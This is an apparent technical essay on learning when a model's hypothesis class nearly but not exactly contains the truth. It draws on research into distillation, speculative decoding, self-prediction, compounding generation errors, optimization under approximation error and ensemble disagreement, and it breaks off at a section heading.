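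Data from a model's own actions can supply some of the information missing from records of other people's actions. An agent that pushed the needle down on randomly chosen days would see storms on only 19% of those days, which would rule out the theory that the needle causes storms. An agent that opened boxes without knowing where the prize was would find a frog half the time.

The training data also needs to show whose action each record describes. Suppose the training records are unlabeled, and half come from the expert and half from the model's random choices. A model that matched this mixture would predict a prize 75% of the time, which is wrong for both the expert and the model. Ortega and colleagues suggest using different symbols for an action the model took and the same action taken by someone else. The records used to train chatbots and agents usually mark who produced each part,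 which makes the distinction fairly easy to learn.

In their training method, the model acts while an expert shows what the expert would have done at each step. This requires an expert during training, and in 2021 they considered learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert when the environment can show whether an action worked, for example when a program passes or fails its tests.

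A model that learns through interaction gets evidence only about the actions it tries in its training environments. Many important interventions, such as giving a new drug to a large population, are too dangerous or expensive to try repeatedly, so developers might use simulators instead. The model then learns how the simulator responds. If the simulator's weather depended on its barometer, the model would learn that pushing the needle down brings storms, which would be true in the simulator but false in the real world.

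## How much does a smaller model lose when it imitates or predicts a larger one?

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. For a language model, the student's loss is the cross-entropy against the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary, whereas ordinary pretraining uses only the token that actually came next.

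Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two possible next tokens, and the student assigns 0.5 to each. The student's cross-entropy is 0.693 nats. The teacher's entropy, which anyone with access to the teacher can calculate, is 0.611 nats. The difference, 0.082 nats, is the KL divergence from teacher to student.

Distillation is an unusually clean test of realizability because the true distribution is a known network. Researchers can measure the student's divergence from the teacher directly on any context, whereas the entropy of human text is unknown and they have to infer it from a fitted constant. They can also label as much text as their compute allows, and choose whether the student can represent the teacher exactly. A student with the same architecture and size as the teacher has zero approximation error, because the teacher's own weights are one of its possible settings.

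A teacher model is only a stand-in for the process that produces human writing. The teacher is a network, so some network of moderate size can represent it, but nobody has shown that the same is true of the human process.

### Students that could copy their teachers exactly

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested students with the same architecture and size as their teachers. Distillation worked as expected for a tiny network that reads handwritten digits when the student was trained with several hundred thousand extra images. The student chose the same label as its teacher on more than 99% of test images.

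Distillation worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, agreed with its teacher on only 77% of test images. The KL divergence from teacher to student averaged 0.84 nats per image, and none of this mismatch was approximation error.

One possible cause of the disagreement between student and teacher was too little data. When Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 generated images while distilling a larger network, agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%. Agreement on the images used for distillation fell to 95% as they added more. When they heavily rotated, flipped and recoloured the photographs, a student agreed with its teacher on only 60% of the images it was training on. More data can't fix a mismatch that exists even on the training images.

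They then tried to improve the training. Going from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised the ResNet-20's agreement with its teacher on the training images from 79% to 83%, and a different optimizer lowered it. It worked better to start the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training reached a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

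This is strong evidence that the students' loss was optimization error. Good weights existed, and gradient descent didn't find them from a random start.

I wouldn't assume this failure is the same size in language models, which train on much more varied data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that when a language-model student was larger than its teacher and trained on enough tokens, its loss on real text matched the teacher's. That is encouraging, but it's a weaker result than zero KL divergence between student and teacher, since two models can have the same average loss and still disagree on individual contexts.

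Copying a teacher more closely doesn't necessarily make a student better at the task. Some students in the CIFAR-100 experiments were more accurate than their teachers, so they can't have copied them exactly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Distillation brought students closer to their teachers, but closeness correlated only weakly with performance. A student's task performance is therefore a poor measure of how closely it matches its teacher.

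### Larger teachers and worse students

When the student is smaller than the teacher, some of the gap between them may be due to size. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) found that larger and more accurate image networks often made worse teachers. It concluded that small students can't mimic large teachers, and found that stopping the teacher's training early helped.

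*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) reported the same problem and proposed adding an assistant network of intermediate size, which learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. According to *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023), one of these experiments used a two-layer student and teachers with four to ten layers. Distilling through the assistant clearly beat distilling directly, and adding more stages helped further but took more computation. Cho and Hariharan had found sequences of distillation steps ineffective, so it isn't clear how widely the method works.

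Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. A common explanation, repeated in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a very strong teacher's probabilities reflect distinctions too subtle for a small student to learn. The paper adds that the best teacher for a student changes during training, so its method starts with simpler teachers and moves to stronger ones.

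But a student's limited size doesn't by itself explain why a better teacher would do harm. If a perfect teacher's probabilities exactly matched those of real text, the distillation loss would be the same, on average, as the ordinary loss on real text. With unlimited data and good training, the student would then reach the best-in-class predictor, so it would do no worse than with ordinary training.

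Busbridge and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which a better but imperfect teacher can produce a worse student. In a small case of this model, the target has two components, with strengths 3 and 4, and the student can represent only the first. A small teacher that also has only the first component learns it at full strength, and so does its student. A larger teacher can represent both components, but the function it learns can have an overall size of at most 4. The full target has size 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so the teacher scales both components down by a fifth. Its error is 1, compared with 4 for the small teacher. But its student learns the first component at a strength of 2.4 instead of 3, so that student's error is slightly larger than that of the small teacher's student.

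In this example, the cap on the teacher causes the harm. Without it, the larger teacher would also pass on the first component at full strength, and the student would lose nothing.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on English web text, and fitted a law to 697 distillation runs:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

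L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student's size N_S and its number of distillation tokens D_S increase. The middle factor compares L_T with L̃_S, the loss the student would have had if it had trained directly on the same amount of text. This factor is close to zero when the teacher is weak, so the student ends up about as good as the teacher, but it approaches one when the teacher is strong, and the student then falls well short.

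Under the law, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small overtrained teacher and a larger compute-optimal one with the same loss should produce equally good students.

The fitted constants are c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A′ = 2,243, α′ = 0.321, B′ = 24,181, β′ = 0.637 and γ′ = 0.764. The table applies the law to a student with 198 million weights, trained on 128 billion distillation tokens. Each teacher was trained on 20 tokens per weight. All losses are measured on real text, in nats per token.

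| Teacher's weights | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 546 million | 2.515 | 2.541 | 0.03 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.251 | 2.452 | 0.20 |
| 4.82 billion | 2.077 | 2.460 | 0.38 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.935 | 2.477 | 0.54 |

The best teacher for this student is roughly ten times its size. An even larger teacher, though better itself, makes the student slightly worse. Training directly on the text would give a loss of 2.484, and the best teacher lowers that by only about 0.03 nats. The harm from an oversized teacher is about as small, and is within the law's typical prediction error of up to 1%. However, Busbridge and colleagues also saw the student's loss rise with oversized teachers in actual training runs.

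Larger students do best with stronger teachers. But a developer who has to spend compute on training the teacher and running it on every distillation token should choose a teacher only slightly larger than the student. With enough compute, direct training always catches up with distillation.

The difference column only approximates the KL divergence from teacher to student, because it averages over real text instead of the teacher's own distribution. The two would be equal if the teacher's probabilities were exactly right. Busbridge and colleagues also measured the KL divergence directly, and it grew with the teacher's size in every case.

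We can also estimate how much of the gap is due to size. Under their law for ordinary training, a model with 198 million weights would have a loss of about 2.378 after unlimited text, which is 0.44 nats above the largest teacher's loss. So roughly four fifths of the 0.54 nats in the last row would remain however much text the student saw. As with the size term in the Chinchilla law, this share includes any failure of training that more text doesn't fix.

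This split fits with another of their results, that distilling from the best possible teacher with unlimited tokens gives about the same loss as training directly on unlimited text. The student's hypothesis class is the same either way, so better training can only bring its loss closer to the minimum that class allows.

The law fails for teachers much better than the ones in the experiments. For a teacher with a loss of 1.22 nats, the estimated entropy of the data, it predicts that this student would reach a loss of about 3.2 with unlimited distillation tokens. That can't be right, because a teacher whose loss equals the entropy matches the true distribution, and the student should then reach about 2.4. The capacity gap must therefore close again somewhere between the best teachers tested and the true distribution.

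Busbridge and colleagues also found that small students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated against real text and usually matched the teacher when they were confident. They fell short mainly where the teacher was most confident. I suspect the students lacked facts the teacher had learned, which would make them spread probability over several tokens where the teacher puts nearly all of it on one, but the measurement doesn't identify what they were missing.

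### Learning from the teacher's answers

Companies often sell access to a model's answers but not to its probabilities, so many imitators train on sampled text. Enough samples would in principle determine the probabilities, but a student model is trained on one or a few answers per question, and only for questions that someone chose to ask.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. The imitators picked up the original's style and persona and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble telling the imitators from the original. The paper concluded that the underlying pretrained model matters most.

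Results from reasoning models suggest that conclusion is too pessimistic. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 samples that included reasoning written by its R1 model. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, students with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights scored about 29%, 56% and 73%, compared with about 80% for R1. A student that sees the intermediate steps can learn to write them out, so it needs to do less computation on each token. But the scores still rise steeply with size, and a student can score nearly as well as its teacher while its token probabilities remain far from the teacher's.

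More recent work suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated an influential set of experiments in which students learned from their teachers' worked solutions to mathematics problems. The students had 0.5 to 32 billion weights and the teachers had 3 to 72 billion, and some students were larger than their teachers. The paper also compared each student's score with its score before distillation, which earlier studies had not done, and found that distillation had made the student worse in most cases. Comparisons between strong and weak teachers in those experiments therefore often showed only which teacher lowered the student's score less. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause open, but their possible explanations include forgetting and a mismatch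 in the style of reasoning.

They then chose 15 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which the teachers were far better than the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those 11, the smaller teacher did better with the smallest students but lost its advantage as the students grew, which they took as a sign of a capacity gap.

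In a second comparison, one teacher wrote short chains of reasoning and a stronger one wrote long chains. The pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's.

These were mostly single runs on small test sets. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds. They also found that the stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct solutions. I conclude that the capacity gap is real but often small, and that developers can usually gain more from a better teacher than they lose from one that is too large.

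### Guessing a larger model's next token

Speculative decoding, which language-model providers use every day, also tests imitation at large scale. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. The target accepts tokens up to the first rejection and replaces the rejected one, and then the process repeats. The rules for accepting and replacing tokens are designed so that the final text has exactly the target's distribution. The draft model therefore affects only the speed, and its acceptance rate measures how well it predicts the target.

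If the draft gives a token probability q and the target gives it p, the target accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). As *LK Losses* (2026) shows, the overall acceptance rate in a context is then

$$\alpha=\sum_x \min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)=1-\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The subtracted term is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The rate reaches 1 only when the two distributions are identical.

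In the earlier example, the draft model gives the two tokens probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the target model gives them (0.7, 0.3). The draft proposes the first token half the time, and the target always accepts it. The other half of the time the draft proposes the second token, which the target accepts with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The overall acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which equals one minus the total variation distance of 0.2 between the two distributions.

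An 80% acceptance rate is commercially valuable but much less impressive as imitation. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses it as an illustrative figure and estimates that it would double the throughput of a model with 405 billion weights at the same cost per token. But if each token has an independent 80% chance of acceptance, the chance that ten in a row are accepted is about 11%.

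*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), one of the papers that introduced the method, reported acceptance rates of 0.5 to 0.9 for draft models about a hundred times smaller than their targets. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since even a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 0.2 on English-to-German translation.

*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) reports acceptance rates for many more pairs of models on sentence-completion tasks. The table shows pairs from the same family. The last column gives a lower bound on the average KL divergence from target to draft, 2(1 − α)², which follows from Pinsker's inequality. The bound assumes that the rates come from the acceptance rule above, applied to the models' unmodified probabilities.

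| Target | Draft | Target's size relative to draft | Acceptance rate | Least possible KL, nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-66B | 125 million | 528 times | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| OPT-66B | 2.7 billion | 24 times | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.5 billion | 220 times | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 4 billion | 28 times | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.5 billion | 28 times | 0.68 | 0.20 |
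| Qwen1.5-14B | 4 billion | 3.5 times | 0.73 | 0.14 |

All of these divergences are well above 0.02 nats, the level at which Henighan and colleagues called image models nearly perfect, even when the draft model is more than a quarter of the target's size. The true values could be much higher, because KL divergence has no upper limit, unlike total variation, which is at most one in any context.

Larger draft models have more of their tokens accepted, but the gain is small relative to the increase in size. Making OPT's draft model about 22 times larger raised the acceptance rate by only seven percentage points. *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that the number of accepted draft tokens grows roughly with the logarithm of the draft model's capacity. Pretraining the draft model raised that number from 5.10 to 5.43, but the gains levelled off after about 50 billion pretraining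 tokens.

The size ratio between draft and target is a poor guide to acceptance on its own. A draft with 125 million weights agreed with OPT-66B more often than with OPT-13B (71% against 60%). Bozorgkhoo and Molybog found that acceptance depends mainly on how well the draft predicts ordinary text, and only weakly on the quality of the target. The distillation result that larger teachers are harder to match uses a different measure, so the findings need not conflict. Larger targets may also be more certain of easy tokens, which could raise acceptance. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* found higher acceptance when the adjusted probabilities were concentrated on fewer tokens.

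### Losses from unlike training data

A draft and a target may also disagree because they learned from different text. *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) found that acceptance could fall when the target was changed from LLaMA to Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations, because the drafts hadn't had this extra training. Making the target larger usually had no significant effect, so a change in the target's training could matter more than a change in its size.

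*AngelSpec* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement because the draft module's size stays the same. It further trained a small module that drafts three tokens ahead, using text generated by the target model. The tests covered mathematics, coding and chat, with the target always choosing its most likely token. The table shows how often the target accepted every drafted token up to each position.

| Position | Before | After | After, given that the previous token was accepted |
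| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 79.9% | 81.4% | 81% |
| Second | 51.8% | 65.3% | 80% |
| Third | 26.6% | 52.4% | 80% |

Further training raised the average over the three positions from 52.8% to 66.4% without adding any weights, so the module's hypothesis class can't have caused that part of the original gap. Before this training, the module's accuracy fell quickly as it predicted further ahead. Afterwards, it stayed at about 80% per token. However, training on the target's own text hardly changed the first position, so something else, possibly the module's size, must cause the remaining 19% of rejections there.

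The distillation experiments have the same limitation, since a student's KL divergence from its teacher on web pages is weak evidence of how well it would match the teacher on other text, such as legal contracts.

### Predicting another model's behaviour

Predicting another model's behaviour is a slightly different task from imitating it. A predictor might need to answer only a narrow question, such as whether the model would choose a short-term or a long-term option in a given situation. That could be much easier than reproducing every token.

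In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model's predictions of its own behaviour were more accurate than the second model's. The first model still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour with further training.

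They interpret the advantage as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model has some access to its own dispositions that an outside observer lacks. If that's right, an outside predictor is at a disadvantage even when it's as large as its target, because it has to infer from examples what the target can access directly. Training on more examples of the target's behaviour should narrow the gap, but the experiment doesn't show how quickly.

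The comparison doesn't isolate the cause as cleanly as the distillation of identical networks did. The two models differed in their original training, so the second may have been less accurate because it behaved differently before the experiment. The advantage also appeared only on simple questions, not on more complex ones such as those about longer outputs. Predicting the answer to a complex question may require nearly as much computation as producing it, and a model that has to answer immediately can't do that much computation, even to predict itself.

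## What can a learner rely on when it is only nearly realizable?

A learner whose hypothesis class excludes the truth still has a firm guarantee about prediction. Take a Bayesian mixture, which gives each hypothesis h a prior weight π(h) and predicts with the weighted average of them all. The probability that the mixture M assigns to a sequence x of n tokens is a sum, and π(h)h(x) is one of its terms, so

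$$M(x)\ge \pi(h)\,h(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad -\ln M(x)\le -\ln h(x)+\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

Averaging over sequences from the true distribution P and subtracting the entropy of P from both sides gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}+n\,\varepsilon_h,$$

where ε_h is the average KL divergence per token from the truth to h. The learner pays the prior cost, ln(1/π(h)), only once, but it pays for the misfit of h on every token.

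Suppose the best hypothesis has a prior cost of 1,000 nats and a misfit of 0.01 nats per token.

| Tokens seen | Prior cost, nats | Misfit cost, nats | Bound per token | Bound per token with no misfit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

The total misfit is small at first, but it exceeds the prior term after 100,000 tokens. The bound holds for every hypothesis at once, so a more complicated one can give a better bound later. One with a prior term of 10,000 nats and a misfit of 0.001 nats per token does so after a million tokens.

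With no misfit, the total excess loss never exceeds 1,000 nats, so the learner is expected to be off by 0.1 nats or more on at most 10,000 tokens, even if it runs forever. With a misfit of 0.01 nats per token, the bound allows errors of that size on 10% of all tokens indefinitely. A nearly realizable learner can therefore have a low error rate, but its errors are no longer guaranteed to stop eventually.

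Demski and Garrabrant use the bound to defend AIXI against the charge that it assumes a computable world. For prediction, AIXI only needs to compete with every computable predictor, whatever the world is like. The known results about its actions are weaker. One assumes that the environment was drawn from AIXI's own prior, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another shows that a version of AIXI that acts on a hypothesis sampled from its current beliefs eventually acts optimally in any environment that behaves like a probabilistic computer program. Both results assume realizability.

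### What the prediction guarantee leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong without realizability even when the prediction bound holds:

- the learner's beliefs can oscillate forever;
- its probabilities may be miscalibrated;
- its estimates of statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily bad;
- its estimates of hidden variables may be bad;
- it may fail to identify causal structure.

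A fair coin can produce the first two. Suppose a learner considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 40% and 60%, and gives them equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner favours one option at odds of around 10^17 to one. Given enough flips, the side that was behind always gets ahead by as much, and the learner becomes just as certain of the other option. It also keeps predicting heads with a probability near 60% or 40%, when the true probability is 50%.

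The misfit here is only 0.020 nats per flip, about the level at which Henighan and colleagues called image models nearly perfect. The learner's first prediction, an even mixture of the two options, was exactly right, and updating on the data made its predictions worse.

A learner can't rely on its estimates of averages, because an average can depend on events too rare to affect the loss much. Suppose a ticket pays a billion dollars with probability one in a million, and a model assigns that outcome a probability of one in ten million. The KL divergence is about 0.0000014 nats per ticket, but the ticket's expected value under the model is $100 instead of $1,000. A larger prize would increase the error in dollars without changing the divergence.

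A learner can predict well and still be wrong about a hidden variable. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high and none of the learner's hypotheses allow for this, it will predict the readings well but become more and more confident of the wrong temperature. It can also be wrong about causal structure, for example by concluding that a falling barometer causes storms, though even a perfect match to the data would not prevent that mistake.

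Demski and Garrabrant describe a learner that oscillates as in the coin example, but its task is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and update on each new proof. No computable distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the learner's prior contains no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing wildly as it learns new theorems.

### How many tokens separate the model from the truth?

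An ideal judge can detect even a small KL divergence per token if the text is long enough. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates how much text the judge would need. The judge knows both distributions and starts with even odds on which one produced the text. Each token then shifts the log odds towards the right answer by the KL divergence, on average. The number of tokens needed to reach odds of 100 to one is therefore about ln 100, or 4.6, divided by the divergence per token.

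People are slower because they overlook most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing each update by a constant slowdown factor, which they guess is between 10 and 290.

| KL divergence, nats per token | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens with a slowdown of 10 | Tokens with a slowdown of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 18 | 180 | 920 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 920 | 4,600 |
| 0.02 | 230 | 2,300 | 11,500 |
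| 0.01 | 460 | 4,600 | 23,000 |

Barnett and Besiroglu combined this with the Chinchilla law to estimate how much compute a model would need before experts could not tell its long outputs from human ones. Epoch AI has called this method the Direct Approach. Under the original law, Chinchilla is about 0.25 nats above the constant, and getting to 0.02 nats would take roughly ten million times its compute. With the refitted coefficients, it would take about 100,000 times its compute. The forecast is rough because the choice of fit changes it a hundredfold, and it also depends on the constant being the entropy of text.

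The method assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that supports this. Across all reward functions that score sequences between 0 and 1, the model's largest possible shortfall in expected reward equals the total variation distance between its distribution over whole sequences and the expert's. That distance is small when no judge can tell the two apart, so the model then scores nearly as well as the expert under any such reward function.

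If a judge can tell the model's output from a human's, there is some reward function on which the model does badly, but it may be one that nobody cares about, such as matching the human rate of semicolons. Barnett and Besiroglu accept this and treat their figure as an upper bound, since a Go program can play brilliantly without playing like a person.

Pretraining loss is an average over human text, but this judge reads the model's own text, where evidence builds up at the rate of the KL divergence from model to truth. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 at every step to a symbol that never appears in human writing. This adds about 0.001 nats per token to the pretraining loss. In the model's own output, the symbol appears about once every thousand tokens, and the first time it does, the judge can be certain that the model wrote the text.

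### Errors that grow with length

That kind of error can make the wrong model look best in training. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens, and 999 documents in 1,000 are ordinary text while the other repeats a single filler symbol throughout. The learner chooses between two models, and neither can use earlier tokens to identify the type of document. Both match ordinary text, but Model A gives the filler symbol a probability of one in a million at every position, and Model B gives it one in a thousand.

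| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss above the entropy, nats per document | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| Loss above the entropy, nats per token | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Generated documents with a stray filler symbol | 0.1% | 63% |

Model A writes much better than Model B, and its main fault is that it never produces the one odd document in a thousand. Log loss penalizes that fault on all 1,000 tokens of the odd document, so training selects Model B. Yet Model B spoils about 10% of 100-token documents and 63% of 1,000-token ones.

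Rohatgi and colleagues study this effect in general. They treat next-token prediction as a case of behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Their measure of distance is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common. They ask for the smallest factor C such that

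$$D^2(\text{learned},\text{truth})\;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\text{models in class}}D^2(\text{model},\text{truth})+\text{error from finite data}.$$

For a realizable learner, the minimum is zero, and Dylan Foster and colleagues had already shown that the remaining error need not grow with sequence length. For a misspecified learner, C depends on the number of steps H and on the method. W is the largest ratio between the true probability of a token and any model's probability for it.

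| Method | Factor C, up to constants |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary next-token training | H ln W, divided by the allowed probability of failure |
| The same, repeated on separate parts of the data, with a robust test to choose among the results | H ln W |
| Training that mixes in the expert's own token probabilities | H times a logarithm of H and the sample size, divided by the allowed probability of failure |
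| Any method based on a loss for each token | at least proportional to H in the worst case |
| The ρ-estimator | a constant |

The ρ-estimator compares every pair of models in the class on whole sequences, using a score that no single surprising sequence can dominate. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid the growth with length, but the estimator's search is impractical for large classes. For a simplified language model with fixed features and a softmax output, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring C close to a constant. With only two tokens, efficient algorithms can divide the factor H by any fixed number, but the running time rises steeply with that number.

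How much this matters for real models is less clear. In the proof that every token-level loss has a factor of at least order H, the best model's distance from the truth is 2^(−H), which stays tiny even when multiplied by H. The construction also gives each position its own set of options, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every position. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying, because Rohatgi and colleagues show that a squared distance of ε² can grow to about ε²H for misfits of any size. If ε is 0.01 and H is 1,000, the squared distance grows from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and the possible shortfall in reward from about 1% to about 30%.

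*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether errors accumulate as trained networks generate text. If a model matched the true distribution, the entropy of the text it generates would equal its log loss on human text. Earlier studies had found that as a model writes, the entropy per step rises and the quality of the text falls. Among models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, larger ones accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones. Scale therefore seems to do little to reduce it, though it does lower the loss on human text.

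The usual remedy is to forbid unlikely tokens, which improves quality but reduces diversity and raises log loss. The study proves that, in principle, a model's entropy could come down without raising log loss, given a tool that predicts how uncertain the rest of a text will be.

Language models can drift when continuing their own text even though they are well calibrated on human text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 public models and reduced the models' loss by less than 0.34%.

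These results don't rule out success on long tasks. The theory counts every departure from the expert's distribution as a loss, and the entropy study covers text that a model writes without outside correction. An agent that runs its own program and reads the error message can often fix a mistake before it causes others.

### Choosing the best action with a slightly wrong model

An agent that searches for good actions has a further problem, even when its model is close to the truth on every input. Two theoretical papers from 2020, one by Simon Du and colleagues and the other by Tor Lattimore and colleagues, study linear learners, which estimate an action's value as a weighted sum of d features.

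Suppose d is 10,000 and each action's features form a vector of length one. We can choose 70 billion such vectors so that any two have a dot product between −0.1 and 0.1. Let one action have a reward of 1 and all the others 0. If the weights equal the good action's feature vector, the linear estimate is exactly 1 for that action and within 0.1 of 0 for every other, so the learner's class contains a function that is nearly right for every action. But the learner sees a reward of 0 until it picks the good action, so it may have to try billions of actions.

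Lattimore and colleagues also proved that if the error is at most ε on every action, a learner can find an action within about ε√d of the best by trying only a modest number of them, where d is the number of features. In the example, ε√d is 10, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.001, it would be 0.1. Whether a problem is close enough to realizable therefore depends on the number of features as well as the error. Du and colleagues showed that in tasks with many steps, an approximation error that is too large for the number of features can force a learner to make exponentially many attempts.

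Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the fact that approximation, estimation and optimization errors are never exactly zero. They argue that any trained system will differ from what its objective specifies, and that strong optimization can turn this difference into failure. The effect is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Because they think nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will cause failure, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

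The first step is right but proves little by itself, because a nonzero error can be negligible. The distribution of the errors matters more. Suppose an agent scores equally good plans with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1. The plan it picks will be overrated by about 0.15 if it chooses from ten plans and about 0.49 if it chooses from a million. This is harmless, since the chosen plan is as good as the rest. But if a few terrible plans get very high scores, a wider search is dangerous because it is more likely to find one. Maier and colleagues think that the conditions for a mild outcome are narrow and that developers can't check them in advance. The Go programs that lost to ring attacks support the point about checking, since their developers did not know about the weakness until an opponent had searched for it.

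### Disagreement between models and the errors they share

If a learner can't avoid errors, it might at least recognize where they are likely. A common method is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show how much of the error this can detect. For any set of models, the following holds exactly:

$$\underbrace{\text{average loss}-\text{entropy}}_{\text{a typical model's excess loss}}=\underbrace{\text{average loss}-\text{pooled loss}}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{\text{pooled loss}-\text{entropy}}_{\text{invisible}}$$

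The pooled loss is the loss of the models' combined prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part the spread. It is zero when all the models agree, and it can be measured without estimating the entropy. The invisible part includes errors the models share, such as those caused by their limited capacity.

Learners can agree completely and still be wrong. For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time and ten learners can only predict 50% or 60%, all ten will settle on 60% after enough flips. Their disagreement is then zero, which could be mistaken for a sign that they have nothing left to learn, but each is still 0.092 nats per flip from the truth.

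In language models, both parts shrink as the model grows, but at different rates. The table shows how much each falls when the number of weights increases tenfold, calculated from the exponents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted.

| Model family | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
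| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

The invisible part of the error falls faster than the visible part in every family, so the share that disagreement reveals rises slowly as models grow. If 20% of the error were visible in a Delphi model, these exponents imply that a model would need about 60,000 times as many weights for half of the error to be visible.

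The fits are also uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report a visible exponent of 0.138 for Pythia in another fit. The size of the invisible part depends on the assumed entropy of text, and with some plausible values the visible share barely rises. A different formula, in which the total excess loss follows a power law, fits the data equally well. If extended far enough, this formula would make the visible part larger than the total, so it must fail at some size.

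Disagreement is still useful. In larger models, it identified the contexts with the biggest errors better than the model's own uncertainty did. However, the researchers estimated those errors by comparison with a reference model, usually a larger one, so they missed any mistake the reference shared. Disagreement was also greater on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, where a warning is especially helpful.

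Ensembles that take less compute to build hide more of the uncertainty. Models that share their early training disagree much less than models trained independently. Adding small trainable modules called LoRA adapters to a partly trained model cuts the disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all its weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding models for disagreeing. This increased the disagreement, but it made the individual models worse by nearly as much.

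### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

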